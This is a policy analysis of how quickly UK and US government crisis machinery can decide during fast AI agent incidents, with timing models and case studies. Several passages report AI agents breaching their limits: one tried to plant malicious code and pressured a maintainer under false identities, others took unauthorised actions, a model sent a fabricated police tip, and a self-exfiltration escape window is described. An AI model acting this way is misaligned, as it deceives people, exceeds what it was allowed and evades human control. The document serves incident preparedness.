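# How quickly governments can decide in a fast-moving AI incident

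## What delays a government's response

Governments handle most emergencies by holding meetings. In the United Kingdom, ministers and officials meet in COBR, the Cabinet committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, to agree the central government's response to an acute crisis. In the United States, the President relies on the National Security Council and its committees of senior officials and, after a significant cyber incident, on a temporary group drawn from several agencies. These meetings bring together the people who know the facts and the people who hold the legal powers. But they take time to arrange, and some incidents in computer networks end, or can no longer be stopped, before a meeting starts.

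AI agents make the problem more pressing. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using software tools such as a browser or code interpreter, so its errors can directly affect other people's systems. When it released joint guidance with five other agencies on 1 May, the US government's cybersecurity agency noted that organisations increasingly build such agents into mission-critical work (CISA, 2026).

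A control incident is a significant action by a highly capable AI agent that breaches the limits of its task or oversight without an operator or attacker directing it. This definition follows voluntary guidance that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026. If an outsider has hijacked the agent with planted instructions, its actions count as instructed and fall outside the definition, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. In one case, during tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of the 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, though the testers had deliberately allowed internet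 access and switched off some safeguards, and investigators found no resulting harm.

In May 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. Some warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This warning is plausible but too general to act on, because a government that wants to respond faster has to know which steps take the most time.

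### The five stages of a response

The total response time runs from the start of an incident until a measure against it takes effect. It divides into five stages:

1. Detection lasts until someone notices that something is wrong. That person is often an engineer, a customer or an outside researcher, with no connection to government.
2. Notification lasts until the news reaches a public body that could act on it.
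3. Assessment and convening is the work of finding out what has happened and how far it has spread, and of getting the right people into a room or onto a call.
4. Decision ends when a person or committee with authority chooses a measure.
5. Execution ends when the measure takes effect: an operator has received the order, found the right servers and cut them off.

Decision latency is the time from when someone notifies the government until someone with authority decides. It covers assessment, convening and decision, and is the part of the delay that a government can control most. Detection and notification depend largely on companies, and execution often does too, since a private firm usually owns the machines.

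The containment window is the time within which a measure can still prevent most of the harm. Its length depends on how fast the incident spreads, how much is left to damage, and whether the damage is reversible. A response can contain an incident only if the total response time is shorter than this window, so a government that decides in ten minutes can still act too late.

Public health officials already time their work in a similar way. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 Digital Toolkit* sets out a target for countries to detect a suspected outbreak within seven days, notify the responsible health authority within one more, and complete early response actions within another seven. Officials time each step separately to find the bottleneck. The target groups everything after notification into one interval, which is reasonable when the response is measured in days. For an incident that lasts an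 afternoon, that grouping would hide whether the delay came from the meeting to decide on a response or the engineering work to carry it out.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the cybersecurity incident response cycle as a model for AI. The cycle has four stages: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review. NIST has since replaced the edition of its guide that set out this cycle. An organisation under attack can use these stages as they stand, but the cycle has no separate step for notifying a government or convening its officials.

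### A worked example

Suppose that a harmful program starts on one machine and the number of affected systems doubles every hour. Detection takes two hours, notification one, assessment and convening three, decision one and execution one. The total response time is eight hours, of which four are decision latency. By the time the response takes effect, the program has reached 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, systems.

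A standing channel is a permanent arrangement for reporting and discussing incidents, either between companies and government or between governments. It can save time because the company's engineers already know whom to call, and someone answers. If the channel makes notification instant, the response takes seven hours and the growth is 128-fold.

A government can also shorten the delay with a pre-delegated decision. Someone with authority approves an action before the emergency and sets its trigger and limits. When the trigger occurs, a named person or an automatic rule carries out the action. An automatic rule that halts an activity when a measurement crosses a threshold is called a circuit breaker. Gruetzemacher's examples include halts in stock trading and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors. If a pre-delegated decision removes the time spent convening and deciding, four hours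 of delay remain, and the growth in that time is 16-fold.

| Stage | Ordinary response | Instant notification | Pre-delegated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Notification | 1 hour | 0 | 1 hour |
| Assessment and convening | 3 hours | 3 hours | 0 |
| Decision | 1 hour | 1 hour | 0 |
| Execution | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Total response time | 8 hours | 7 hours | 4 hours |
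| Growth in affected systems | 256-fold | 128-fold | 16-fold |

The two measures combine. With both in place the response takes three hours and the growth is eightfold.

If only 256 machines are vulnerable, the program in this example reaches half of them at hour seven. The containment window closes then, because no later measure can prevent most of the harm. The ordinary response takes effect at hour eight, when the program reaches the last machine. With instant notification, the measure takes effect at hour seven, as the window closes, and saves 128 machines. With a pre-delegated decision, it saves 240.

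How much a delay matters depends on how it compares with the time the number of affected systems takes to double. If the number doubled once a day, eight hours would add only about 26 per cent, and a government would lose little by holding its meeting. If it doubled every ten minutes, even the four-hour response would allow 24 doublings, and the number would grow nearly 17 million-fold. No reform of government procedure would help much in that case. The measure would have to be built into the affected systems and take effect without waiting for a telephone call.

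### What the example leaves out

The arithmetic assumes that growth continues unchecked, which is reasonable for the early hours of an incident but not for its later days. Growth slows as a program runs out of vulnerable machines and as system owners disconnect their machines without waiting for ministers to act. Starting from one machine, 48 hourly doublings would give 281 trillion, far more computers than exist.

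It also assumes a correct diagnosis. This matters most for the pre-delegated decision, because the three hours it removes include assessment as well as convening. The person who writes the trigger therefore has to assess the incident before it happens. That is hard with AI systems, because it can take weeks to understand why one has gone wrong, according to In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for the US intelligence agencies. For this reason, In-Q-Tel wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system in the meantime. Acting without a diagnosis is also risky. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that an organisation could suspend far more than it needs to if it fails to grasp how far an incident extends.

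Advance work can reduce that risk but not remove it. Saul (2026), who manages an incident-response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to draw up a containment decision tree for an AI system beforehand, asking what they can isolate without breaking production and what they would lose by doing nothing. The second question is easy to forget because a wrong action taken under pre-delegated authority will attract an inquiry, while the harm from four hours' hesitation tends to be hard to separate from the rest of the damage.

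Lastly, the measure has to work. Disconnecting an infected computer is the obvious remedy for an ordinary intrusion, but an AI agent may have access to many tools and connected services, so isolating one computer may not stop it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the NIST workshop raised this difficulty and identified revoking the agent's credentials as one area that needs more attention. If the first measure fails, the government has to repeat some of the stages, and the program will have kept doubling in the meantime.

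The example probably understates the value of standing channels, because it credits them only with faster notification. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the formal report that a company submits to a designated authority after an incident from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. A formal report can at most shorten notification. Officials who have talked to a company's engineers every month should also need less time to understand them during an incident, which would shorten the three hours of assessment. Much also depends on who answers the phone. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended at least one US government hotline with staff trained to recognise and respond to AI emergencies.

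### Why slow detection can matter more than slow decisions

In the example, saving an hour at any stage has the same effect. Cutting detection from two hours to one results in 128-fold growth, as does instant notification. Detection still deserves special attention because in practice it can be by far the longest stage, and a government cannot convene a meeting about an incident until someone has noticed it.

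Slow detection can delay a response more than slow decisions do. In Uganda's 2022 Ebola outbreak, the disease emerged on 5 August, health workers detected it and notification followed on 17 September, and the early response came on 26 September. Lamorde (2023), who presented these dates, counted 46 days to detection, but the dates are 43 days apart. Going by the dates, detection took 43 of the 52 days, so an instant decision would have saved nine days at most, while instant detection would have saved more than six weeks. Ugandan authorities used the 7-1-7 timings to look for bottlenecks, and when Ebola returned in 2025 they detected it in ten days and began their response in one (Global Health NOW, 2026). The largest saving came in detection, which had been the slowest stage, but a single later outbreak is not enough to prove that the timings caused the improvement.

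Some AI incidents have involved similar delays. A fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 went undetected for 72 days, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by the co-founder of a security company. The four hours that a pre-delegated decision saves in the example are about a quarter of one per cent of that time, though a false tip does not multiply as a worm does. The same article reports that 84 days passed between a breach in Australia and OpenAI's notice to the Australian government, but this figure covers both detection and notification, so it does not show which was slow.

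Part of the difficulty is technical. Ordinary monitoring of networks and devices may miss an agent's unauthorised actions, ExecutiveGov reports. An agent working through a legitimate account may show few of the signs that conventional alarms detect. Wasil and colleagues suggest sources of warning that do not depend on alarms, including regular government interviews with staff at AI companies, tests of models before release and a clear route for whistleblowers. These would mostly reveal dangerous capabilities before an incident and would be less useful once one had begun.

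Late detection can also permanently end the chance to contain an AI system. Gruetzemacher describes a narrow period, the self-exfiltration window, in which a highly capable AI system has begun to operate independently but still relies on computers and networks that people can identify. Once the system has established itself in many places, cutting off any one of them achieves little. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (July 2025) similarly says that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Both sources describe possible incidents and give no measured length for the window.

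Decision latency still matters, and it makes up a larger share of the total delay when detection is faster. If software raises the alarm within seconds, the response in the example takes six hours, and the government spends four of them assessing the incident, convening and deciding.

### Stopping the cause and managing the consequences

The containment window is the time available to stop the cause of an incident, whether that is a program that is spreading or an agent that is still acting. A government also has to manage the consequences by keeping hospitals open, restoring services, telling the public what to do and paying for the damage. These two jobs have different deadlines, so a response can come far too late to contain the incident but still be in good time to manage its consequences.

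Gruetzemacher divides the work into containment (halting the incident), threat neutralisation (removing its cause) and recovery. Containment is the urgent part. Neutralisation may take much longer, but it has to come before anyone relaxes the containment measures, or the threat may return at nearly its former strength. The US guidance of October 2026 similarly advises companies to verify containment before they restart an agent.

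Wasil and colleagues propose that, within 48 hours of detecting warning signs of runaway AI development, the US government should halt the system's further development, secure its weights (the learned parameters that make up the model) and organise a meeting of AI and national security experts. These steps need separate deadlines, because a meeting on the second day may be soon enough to plan the months ahead, but securing the weights that day would be too late if someone had copied them on the first.

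An incident's consequences also impose deadlines, some of them short. A hospital that loses power has only as long as its generators last. Stopping the cause can create more such deadlines. Shutting down a network to contain an agent also cuts off the network's other users, so whoever authorises the shutdown starts a second emergency for officials to manage. A committee of ministers is good at what managing these consequences requires, such as weighing one region's needs against another's and finding money. In the example with 256 vulnerable machines, ministers who first meet at hour ten are too late to save any of the machines, but they can still decide which hospitals get engineers first.

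## How COBR is convened and decides

Before ministers can decide anything in COBR, officials have to hear about the incident, judge how serious it is and convince the Prime Minister's Office that a meeting is worthwhile. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK Cabinet Office's manual for handling crises across central government, sets out this procedure for every kind of crisis, malicious or accidental. Some crises, such as an outbreak of disease abroad, may give weeks of warning. Others give almost none, and the manual's examples of these include a cyber attack on the health and social care system. Officials follow the same steps in both cases, but faster when the crisis is sudden.

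### The lead department

Most emergencies never reach COBR because British practice is to take decisions at the lowest level that can cope. The emergency services, councils and NHS bodies handle most incidents on their own. When an emergency is too much for them, a lead government department takes charge, usually the one responsible for that policy area. The Treasury, for example, leads when something disrupts critical financial services. The lead department coordinates other departments, draws up a plan, talks to the companies in its sector and briefs ministers. The Cabinet Office follows events through the department's situation reports, and either can propose escalating to COBR.

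The thresholds for convening COBR are qualitative. They include consequences felt nationally, effects that cascade from one sector to another, a problem beyond the lead department's powers, an event so unusual that existing plans do not fit it, and parliamentary and media interest. Several of these signs appear only after the damage has spread. An AI agent copying itself between servers, for example, might not close any hospitals or make headlines for hours. Officials do not have to wait for such effects, because the legal definition of an emergency includes events that may cause serious damage, but someone then has to argue for a meeting based on harm that has not yet happened.

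The lead department remains responsible for dealing with the cause of a crisis even while COBR is meeting. Under the Amber Book, the Cabinet Office coordinates across government, while the lead department works to stop the situation escalating and deals with the main impact. If that department already has the power to stop an incident and knows how, it can act without waiting for COBR to meet.

But an AI incident may have no obvious lead department. For example, an agent built by a US company and running on a cloud provider's servers might disable a hospital's appointment system. The departments responsible for technology, health and security could each claim the case, or hope that another would take it. The Cabinet Office leads the response until the Prime Minister's Office names a department. This keeps work moving, but it leaves coordinators in charge of a problem that needs specialists.

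### From the first alert to the calling notice

The Cabinet Office can learn of an incident from departments and local responders, or from the National Security Watchkeepers, a team that monitors public sources around the clock. Response plans can also set thresholds in advance that trigger a notification when an incident crosses them. The watchkeepers should save time at night and at weekends, but public sources contain only what somebody has already noticed and published. Monitoring them would have helped little with the fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, which nobody had noticed.

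The Cabinet Office then assesses the threat to people, the environment and infrastructure, the number of sectors affected, and whether the lead department can still cope. If the incident meets the threshold for COBR, or sets off one of the triggers in a response plan, officials advise the Prime Minister's Office to activate the arrangements. The Prime Minister's Office makes the decision even when a trigger has gone off. These triggers can therefore shorten the assessment, but they are not pre-delegated decisions. Approval from the Prime Minister's Office convenes a meeting without authorising any measure against the incident.

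The Amber Book says there is no presumption in favour of activating a central response, but advises that "in cases of doubt it is generally better to do so", even if the government later stands it down. This is sound advice for a fast incident, because wasting an afternoon on an unnecessary meeting does less harm than calling a necessary one too late and losing hours that cannot be recovered.

Meetings take time and energy, some of it from the people fighting the incident. The Institute for Government's *COBR (COBRA)* quotes several complaints about this. Charles Clarke, Home Secretary during the London bombings of July 2005, warned against "taking up the energies of the key operational people". Andy Hayman, a former assistant commissioner of the Metropolitan Police, did not want operational staff running around servicing meetings and achieving nothing. The problem could be worse in an AI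 incident, where perhaps only a handful of engineers understand what the agent is doing and every briefing takes one of them away. COBR's staff can reduce the burden by posting a colleague to the lead department's operations centre to relay questions and answers, so that the specialists don't have to be called into a meeting.

Once Downing Street agrees, the Cabinet Office settles the time, agenda and attendees with the chair and sends a calling notice. COBR has no fixed membership, so officials have to work out who is needed each time. If the chair consents, a minister who cannot attend may send a junior minister with authority to make binding decisions.

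### The situation report and the meeting

COBR works from a single situation report, the Commonly Recognised Information Picture. The secretariat compiles it from returns sent in by departments and agencies, challenges any that look wrong, and presents the report on screen at the start of key meetings. It covers what has happened, the wider effects, the trends and the upcoming decisions. This takes time, but ministers who start from different facts can waste a whole meeting establishing what is going on. In an AI incident, a private company would hold many of the important facts, so the quality of the report would depend on what the company had told officials.

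Officials normally meet first, in COBR (O), to identify what ministers need to settle. Ministers then meet in COBR (M), usually chaired by the Prime Minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the lead department's Secretary of State. The strongest reason for holding this meeting is that its decisions bind the whole government. If one minister wants to disconnect a cloud provider and another is responsible for hospitals that depend on it, COBR can settle the matter in one sitting. The secretariat issues the agreed actions very soon afterwards, and each minister must ensure that their department carries them out. If a company has to take the action, the department still has to contact it.

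The Amber Book gives an indicative timetable for this cycle, starting on the second day of a crisis:

| Time after the first huddle | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretariat holds a short meeting, or huddle |
| 1 hour | Departments send in their returns |
| 2 hours | The secretariat issues the situation report |
| 3 hours | Officials meet |
| 5 hours | Departments send in updated returns |
| 6 hours | The secretariat issues a second situation report |
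| 7 hours | Ministers meet |

This timetable is a planned routine, not a measure of the fastest COBR can work. In the first days COBR may run around the clock, departments have to be ready to attend at short notice, and officials can adapt the arrangements to the crisis. Most of the hours in the timetable go to collecting, compiling and reading reports, so a company that gave officials a live view of the incident might save more time than faster travel by ministers would.

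It also shows how waiting for ministers delays a response. In the earlier example, the program doubled its reach every hour, with two hours for detection, one for notification and one for execution. If officials could decide at their three-hour meeting, the measure would take effect at hour seven, when the program had reached 128 machines. If the decision had to wait for ministers, the measure would take effect at hour eleven. If only 256 machines were vulnerable, the program would have reached them all by hour eight.

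Officials who attend COBR should have the authority to commit their departments' resources at short notice, which may be enough to isolate a government system. An order that affects several sectors or places a heavy burden on the public is more likely to need ministers. A government that wants to use the earlier meeting for containment therefore has to decide beforehand what officials may do there.

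### The wait for the first meeting

The activation procedure sets no deadline for the first meeting. The Cabinet Office agrees the date and time with the chair, in consultation with the Prime Minister's Office. Timing can be ad hoc and may depend on when ministers are available, according to the Institute for Government, although officials can convene without them.

On 11 September 2001, after the attack on the World Trade Center, the Cabinet Secretary, Richard Wilson, chaired COBR until ministers and then the Prime Minister could attend. The government used COBR to decide to close UK airspace immediately. The Institute for Government gives the order of these events but no clock times, so the case is evidence that COBR can start work without ministers, but it doesn't show how many minutes COBR needs.

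COBR's first meeting on Covid-19 is easier to date, but its date is a poor measure of how quickly the government decided. The committee met in January 2020, before the UK had recorded a case, so it arguably met before the domestic emergency began. The Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, missed the first five meetings. In a case like this, the time until someone takes a decision that changes what happens matters more than the time until the first meeting.

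The Cabinet Office could time COBR much as health officials time outbreak responses under the 7-1-7 target, by recording when it first heard of an incident, when officials first met and when somebody first decided on a measure. It probably already has much of this information, because the secretariat takes minutes of every COBR meeting. Publishing the median times for sudden emergencies would be more useful than setting a target, because a target for the first meeting could encourage officials to meet before they had anything to decide.

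### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers, crashing machines around the world. The company withdrew the update the same morning, which protected computers that had not yet received it. But many that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to download a fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand, often one at a time.

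COBR could have done almost nothing about the cause, however quickly it met. Even if ministers had already been in the briefing room when the first screens failed, they would have had to establish that a software fault, not an attack, was responsible, and then work out whose software it was. They could have asked CrowdStrike to withdraw the update, but the company had every reason to do that anyway. The containment window closed when the faulty file had reached most of the computers that were going to take it, and only CrowdStrike could act before then.

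The consequences lasted much longer. Hospitals, doctors' surgeries and airlines needed working systems, and the public needed to know whether the country was under attack. Even if COBR first met in the afternoon, it could still help the departments for health, transport and technology meet these needs and avoid contradicting one another.

COBR can sometimes affect the cause of an emergency. In 2001 the government closed airspace to try to prevent further attacks, which it could do because the state controls the airspace. Both in that case and in the CrowdStrike incident, the response depended on who could stop the harm. CrowdStrike also knew its own product and wanted the fault to end. A control incident could be harder, because the company may not know that its agent is responsible, may disagree about the danger, or may be unable to stop a copy running on someone else's servers. A minister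 with the legal power to order a shutdown might then make a difference, if the order reached somebody able to carry it out.

### Emergency regulations

Most crises do not need new law. Where existing powers fall short, the government can ask Parliament to pass a bill on an accelerated timetable. If even that would take too long, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows the government to make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that take effect before Parliament has voted on them. Within limits set by the 2004 Act, these regulations can do nearly anything an Act of Parliament can.

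The monarch makes the regulations by Order in Council, on the advice of ministers. If waiting for an Order would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them instead. The Amber Book lists four tests:

- An emergency must exist within the meaning of the Act.
- The provisions must be necessary.
- The need for them must be urgent.
- They must be appropriate and proportionate.

The government must also agree collectively to use the powers. The lead department advises the Prime Minister and drafts the regulations. It must consult the devolved governments if the regulations will apply in their territory, unless urgency prevents this.

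The regulations last at most 30 days, although the government can make new ones. A minister must lay them before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days after that unless both Houses approve them. Parliament votes after the regulations are made, so it does not slow the first use of the powers. The delay comes from within government, where lawyers have to draft an enforceable instruction for an incident they only partly understand, and ministers have to agree to it.

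Nobody knows how long that would take. By April 2025 no government had used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the Amber Book treats them as a last resort. Lawyers could prepare draft regulations requiring a company to suspend an AI system, which would save some writing time, but the regulations would still have to meet the four tests. Officials would have to assess the incident first, because whether a shutdown is necessary and proportionate depends on what the system is doing and who relies on it. The regulations would also be of limited use against servers abroad. They look better suited to the days after an incident, when the government might need to ration repair services or keep a dangerous system switched off against its owner's wishes.

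### The announcement of 12 October 2026

The government has since acknowledged that its existing arrangements may be too slow for AI agents. Serious incidents involving agents could unfold faster and have a wider impact than the emergencies that existing response mechanisms are designed to handle, according to Qazinform's paraphrase of the 12 October 2026 announcement in *UK government raises concerns over autonomous AI agents*. The official text, whose opening appeared in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), presented preparation for such incidents as one of several measures, alongside stronger cyber defences and a review of legal protections.

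In a speech in London the same day, AI minister Kanishka Narayan called a breach of the country's cyber defences "likely, if not inevitable" (LBC, *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*). He also announced that the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute to "develop robust ways" of responding to and containing agent incidents (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Including containment matters because a plan that only managed consequences would leave the fastest part of the problem to the companies.

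In August, after a series of incidents during tests of AI models, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had already called for real-time oversight and clear response plans. He warned that detection after the event would not be enough.

So far the government has committed only to working out what to do. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the package contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. A month later, HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) said the government still had to work through the details with Parliament, technical experts and operators. The government is also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A wider National Cyber Action Plan was due in the summer, according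 to the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), but in October Narayan was still promising it "soon".

The government has moved faster on funding. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 24 October it announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, along with investment in AI tools that look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This should help officials understand dangerous systems and may prevent some incidents, but it does not settle who has the authority to give which orders when an incident begins.

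The Cabinet Office comprehensively reviews its manual, the Amber Book, every five years, but can do so sooner after a novel crisis or when policy changes. It could use a revision to name a lead department for agent incidents and specify which containment decisions officials may take before ministers meet.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Nine days after Narayan's speech, the government had to deal with an incident that moved faster than COBR's day-two timetable. It involved PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers behind most websites. Lee reports in *PHP vulnerabilities* that in August the security companies Wiz and Calif had separately used advanced AI models to help find serious flaws in it. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a vulnerable server. PHP's developers prepared a fix in private, then released it a day early, on 21 October, because details had leaked.

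Attackers responded quickly. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, reported thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours (LBC, *'Millions' of exploitation attempts as 'critical' flaw sees websites taken offline*, 2026). His figures count attempts on Cloudflare's network, not successful break-ins. Even so, a government that first heard of the flaws in the announcement and followed the day-two timetable would have held its officials' meeting an hour after the attempts reached the hundreds of thousands.

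Technology minister Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that OpenAI, whose technology Calif had used, briefed the NCSC the week before, and that the British government acted ahead of the disclosure. By Thursday 22 October, 32 government services were offline and four were partly unavailable, largely as a precaution, according to LBC's *Thirty-two Government services offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue*. Downing Street reported no effect on large public-facing critical services. The briefing came at least six weeks after the discovery, but the outcome might have been worse without it.

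Individual organisations could also take the necessary decisions themselves, without collective agreement from ministers. LBC's *Websites across whole internet may go dark* reported that, before the fix came out, the NCSC advised any organisation that could not repair its systems immediately to consider taking them offline. Oxford City Council, the City of Edinburgh Council and the Office for Budget Responsibility all took their websites down. Disconnection also bought time for repairs. Narayan had said that the government's monitoring service had cut the average wait for a fix from 50 days to eight. Even eight days is far too long when attacks arrive within the hour.

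On 23 October the government used the disruption to promote its advice that households keep three days of emergency supplies, and the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, admitted at a meeting about wildfires that Britain had been "on the back foot" in past emergencies, according to *UK tells public to keep three days' emergency supplies at home* (2026).

An AI agent running on its developer's servers would be harder to deal with this way. Possible victims could still disconnect their own systems if someone warned them in time, but the agent could move on to other targets until the developer or its cloud provider shut it down.

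## How the National Security Council and US cyber groups respond

The United States has no single committee that does COBR's job. The National Security Council (NSC) advises the President on issues that involve several departments, and separate groups coordinate the agencies dealing with a cyber incident. A contested decision may pass through three levels of committees before it reaches the President. Agencies can do much in the meantime under their existing powers, so the government often acts faster than the time to a presidential decision suggests.

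### The route to the President

The President chairs the NSC, whose members include the Vice President and the secretaries of state, defence, energy and the treasury. Two committees handle most of its business beforehand. The Deputies Committee consists of the departments' second-ranking officials, and the Principals Committee consists of the secretaries themselves. Below them, the Cyber Response Group brings together senior officials from the departments, the intelligence agencies and law enforcement to deal with cyber incidents.

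The rules for cyber incidents come from the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), usually called PPD-41, and from the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). Together with the NSC's ordinary procedure, they produce this route:

1. The agency that first learns of an incident notifies the other agencies concerned.
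2. The Cyber Response Group hears what the agencies are doing and considers the options.
3. If it needs guidance from higher up, it makes a recommendation to the Deputies Committee.
4. The deputies settle the matter or pass it to the Principals Committee.
5. The principals settle it or take it to the President.

The directive requires agencies to notify one another "rapidly" but doesn't specify a number of hours, and neither text sets a deadline for the later steps. The President can also skip those later steps, and an adviser who thinks the matter is urgent can go directly to the President. The full process therefore describes what happens when officials disagree or have time to be thorough.

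Those responding to a cyber incident can disagree for good reasons. The FBI may want to leave an intruder alone for a day to learn who he is and where else he has been, while the victim wants him out at once. If the intruder is a foreign spy, the intelligence agencies may have a third view. A committee can weigh these aims against each other, which no single agency is well placed to do, but the intruder stays in the network until the committee decides.

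### What triggers the cyber groups

PPD-41 reserves its special arrangements for significant cyber incidents, meaning those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties or public health and safety. Because likely harm is enough, officials can use the arrangements before the damage occurs, as in Britain. The White House published a severity scale of 0 to 5 with the directive, and incidents at level 3 or above count as significant.

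The Cyber Unified Coordination Group is the temporary body that coordinates the agencies' work on one such incident. The NSC's committees or the Cyber Response Group can order its formation, and two or more of the agencies that normally sit in the Response Group can request it. It must also form when a significant incident affects a company on the Secretary of Homeland Security's list of infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

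| Body | What brings it together | Deadline to meet | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Response Group | Regular meetings, plus others at the request of the President's homeland security adviser | None | Coordinate policy and recommend options |
| Cyber Unified Coordination Group | An order from above, a request from two agencies, or an incident at a listed company | None | Coordinate the agencies' operations |
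| Deputies and Principals Committees | A question that a lower group cannot settle | None | Settle policy between departments and order a coordination group to form |
| President | Advice from the committees or directly from an adviser | None | Give orders to the departments, within the law |

The only deadline attached to a coordination group is that officials must report on its work within 30 days after it ends. The mandatory trigger, like the triggers in British response plans, does not authorise any measure against the cause of the incident, and somebody must still judge that the incident is significant.

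A coordination group also cannot give its members orders. Each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise. If an incident at one civilian agency disrupts services to the public, the other agencies can send a written recommendation about restarting the affected system, but the agency that owns the system decides. This leaves the decision with the people who know the system best, but it also means the group has to persuade a reluctant agency or refer the dispute upwards.

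The directive saves some time by letting the main work start before any of these groups meet. The FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security leads technical help to victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence work, all at the same time. Each participating agency must also have a trained senior executive ready to represent it in a coordination group, so that finding one doesn't delay the response.

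An incident involving an AI agent could fall under PPD-41, because the directive's definition of a cyber incident does not require an attacker. An agent that breaks into a company's servers would qualify. The fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to classify, since a false message sent through a working channel does not obviously endanger any computer or the data on it. Having the FBI lead investigations reflects an assumption that a foreign state may be behind a serious incident. In a control incident, the FBI would be questioning the company whose engineers' help it needed, and the company's lawyers might want to check the answers first.

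### SolarWinds as a timed test

On 8 December 2020 the US security company FireEye announced that hackers had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences. Its staff had become suspicious when somebody registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account. They traced the break-in to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. The attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had hidden malicious code in Orion updates that up to 18,000 customers installed.

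| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | The attackers are inside SolarWinds' network by this date |
| 26 March 2020 | The first updates containing the malicious code reach customers |
| Late May 2020 | The Justice Department notices suspicious traffic from one of its Orion servers |
| 8 December 2020 | FireEye discloses the theft of its tools |
| 12 December 2020 | FireEye alerts SolarWinds, and NSC officials meet about the intrusions |
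| 13 December 2020 | FireEye publishes its findings, and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, issues an emergency directive |
| 16 December 2020 | The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announce a Cyber Unified Coordination Group |

In a directive issued on a Sunday night, CISA told civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions of Orion immediately and to report back by noon on Monday. The decision seems to have taken about a day, counting from the NSC's meeting on Saturday. Counting from 8 December gives five days, but for most of that time the government knew only that FireEye had been a victim and had no reason to suspect Orion.

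The agencies announced the coordination group three days after the directive. They did not say when they had formed it, so it may have started work earlier, but CISA did not need to wait for it. The national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, was in Europe when the news broke and cut his trip short on 15 December, two days after agencies received their orders. That week FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy also took control of an internet address from which the malicious code received instructions, and used it to disable many of the copies still running.

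Detection took far longer than any of these steps. The malicious updates had been reaching customers for 262 days when CISA issued its directive. If the coordination group had met that same night, it would have saved at most three days, a little over one per cent of the time since the first malicious update.

According to a 2023 investigation by Wired, the Justice Department found the suspicious traffic more than six months before FireEye's announcement and brought in outside experts, but nobody recognised that the fault lay in a product thousands of others were using. The department said it told CISA at the time. The people with the evidence did not know it pointed to an emergency, though someone comparing odd findings from several agencies might have realised this.

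By December the directive could only partly fix the problem, because the attackers had already used Orion to set up other ways into the networks that interested them most, and these stayed open after an agency disconnected Orion. In February 2021 the White House said that nine federal agencies and about 100 companies had been compromised. Finding and removing the intruders took months, which gave the coordination group time to be useful. The White House formed another group in March 2021 to respond to attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers, this time inviting private companies to take part, and stood both groups down in April.

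SolarWinds was an espionage campaign, and the attackers wanted to stay hidden. A one-day response could be far too slow against an agent or worm that spreads openly. In the worked example, the containment window closed after seven hours.

### Whom an emergency directive binds

CISA could act so quickly in 2020 because Congress had already given the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to issue emergency directives, which CISA exercises. CISA can use this power only when a known or reasonably suspected threat, weakness or incident poses a substantial danger to an agency's information security. It can then order the agency to take any lawful action with its systems to protect them. It doesn't need a committee vote or the agency's agreement.

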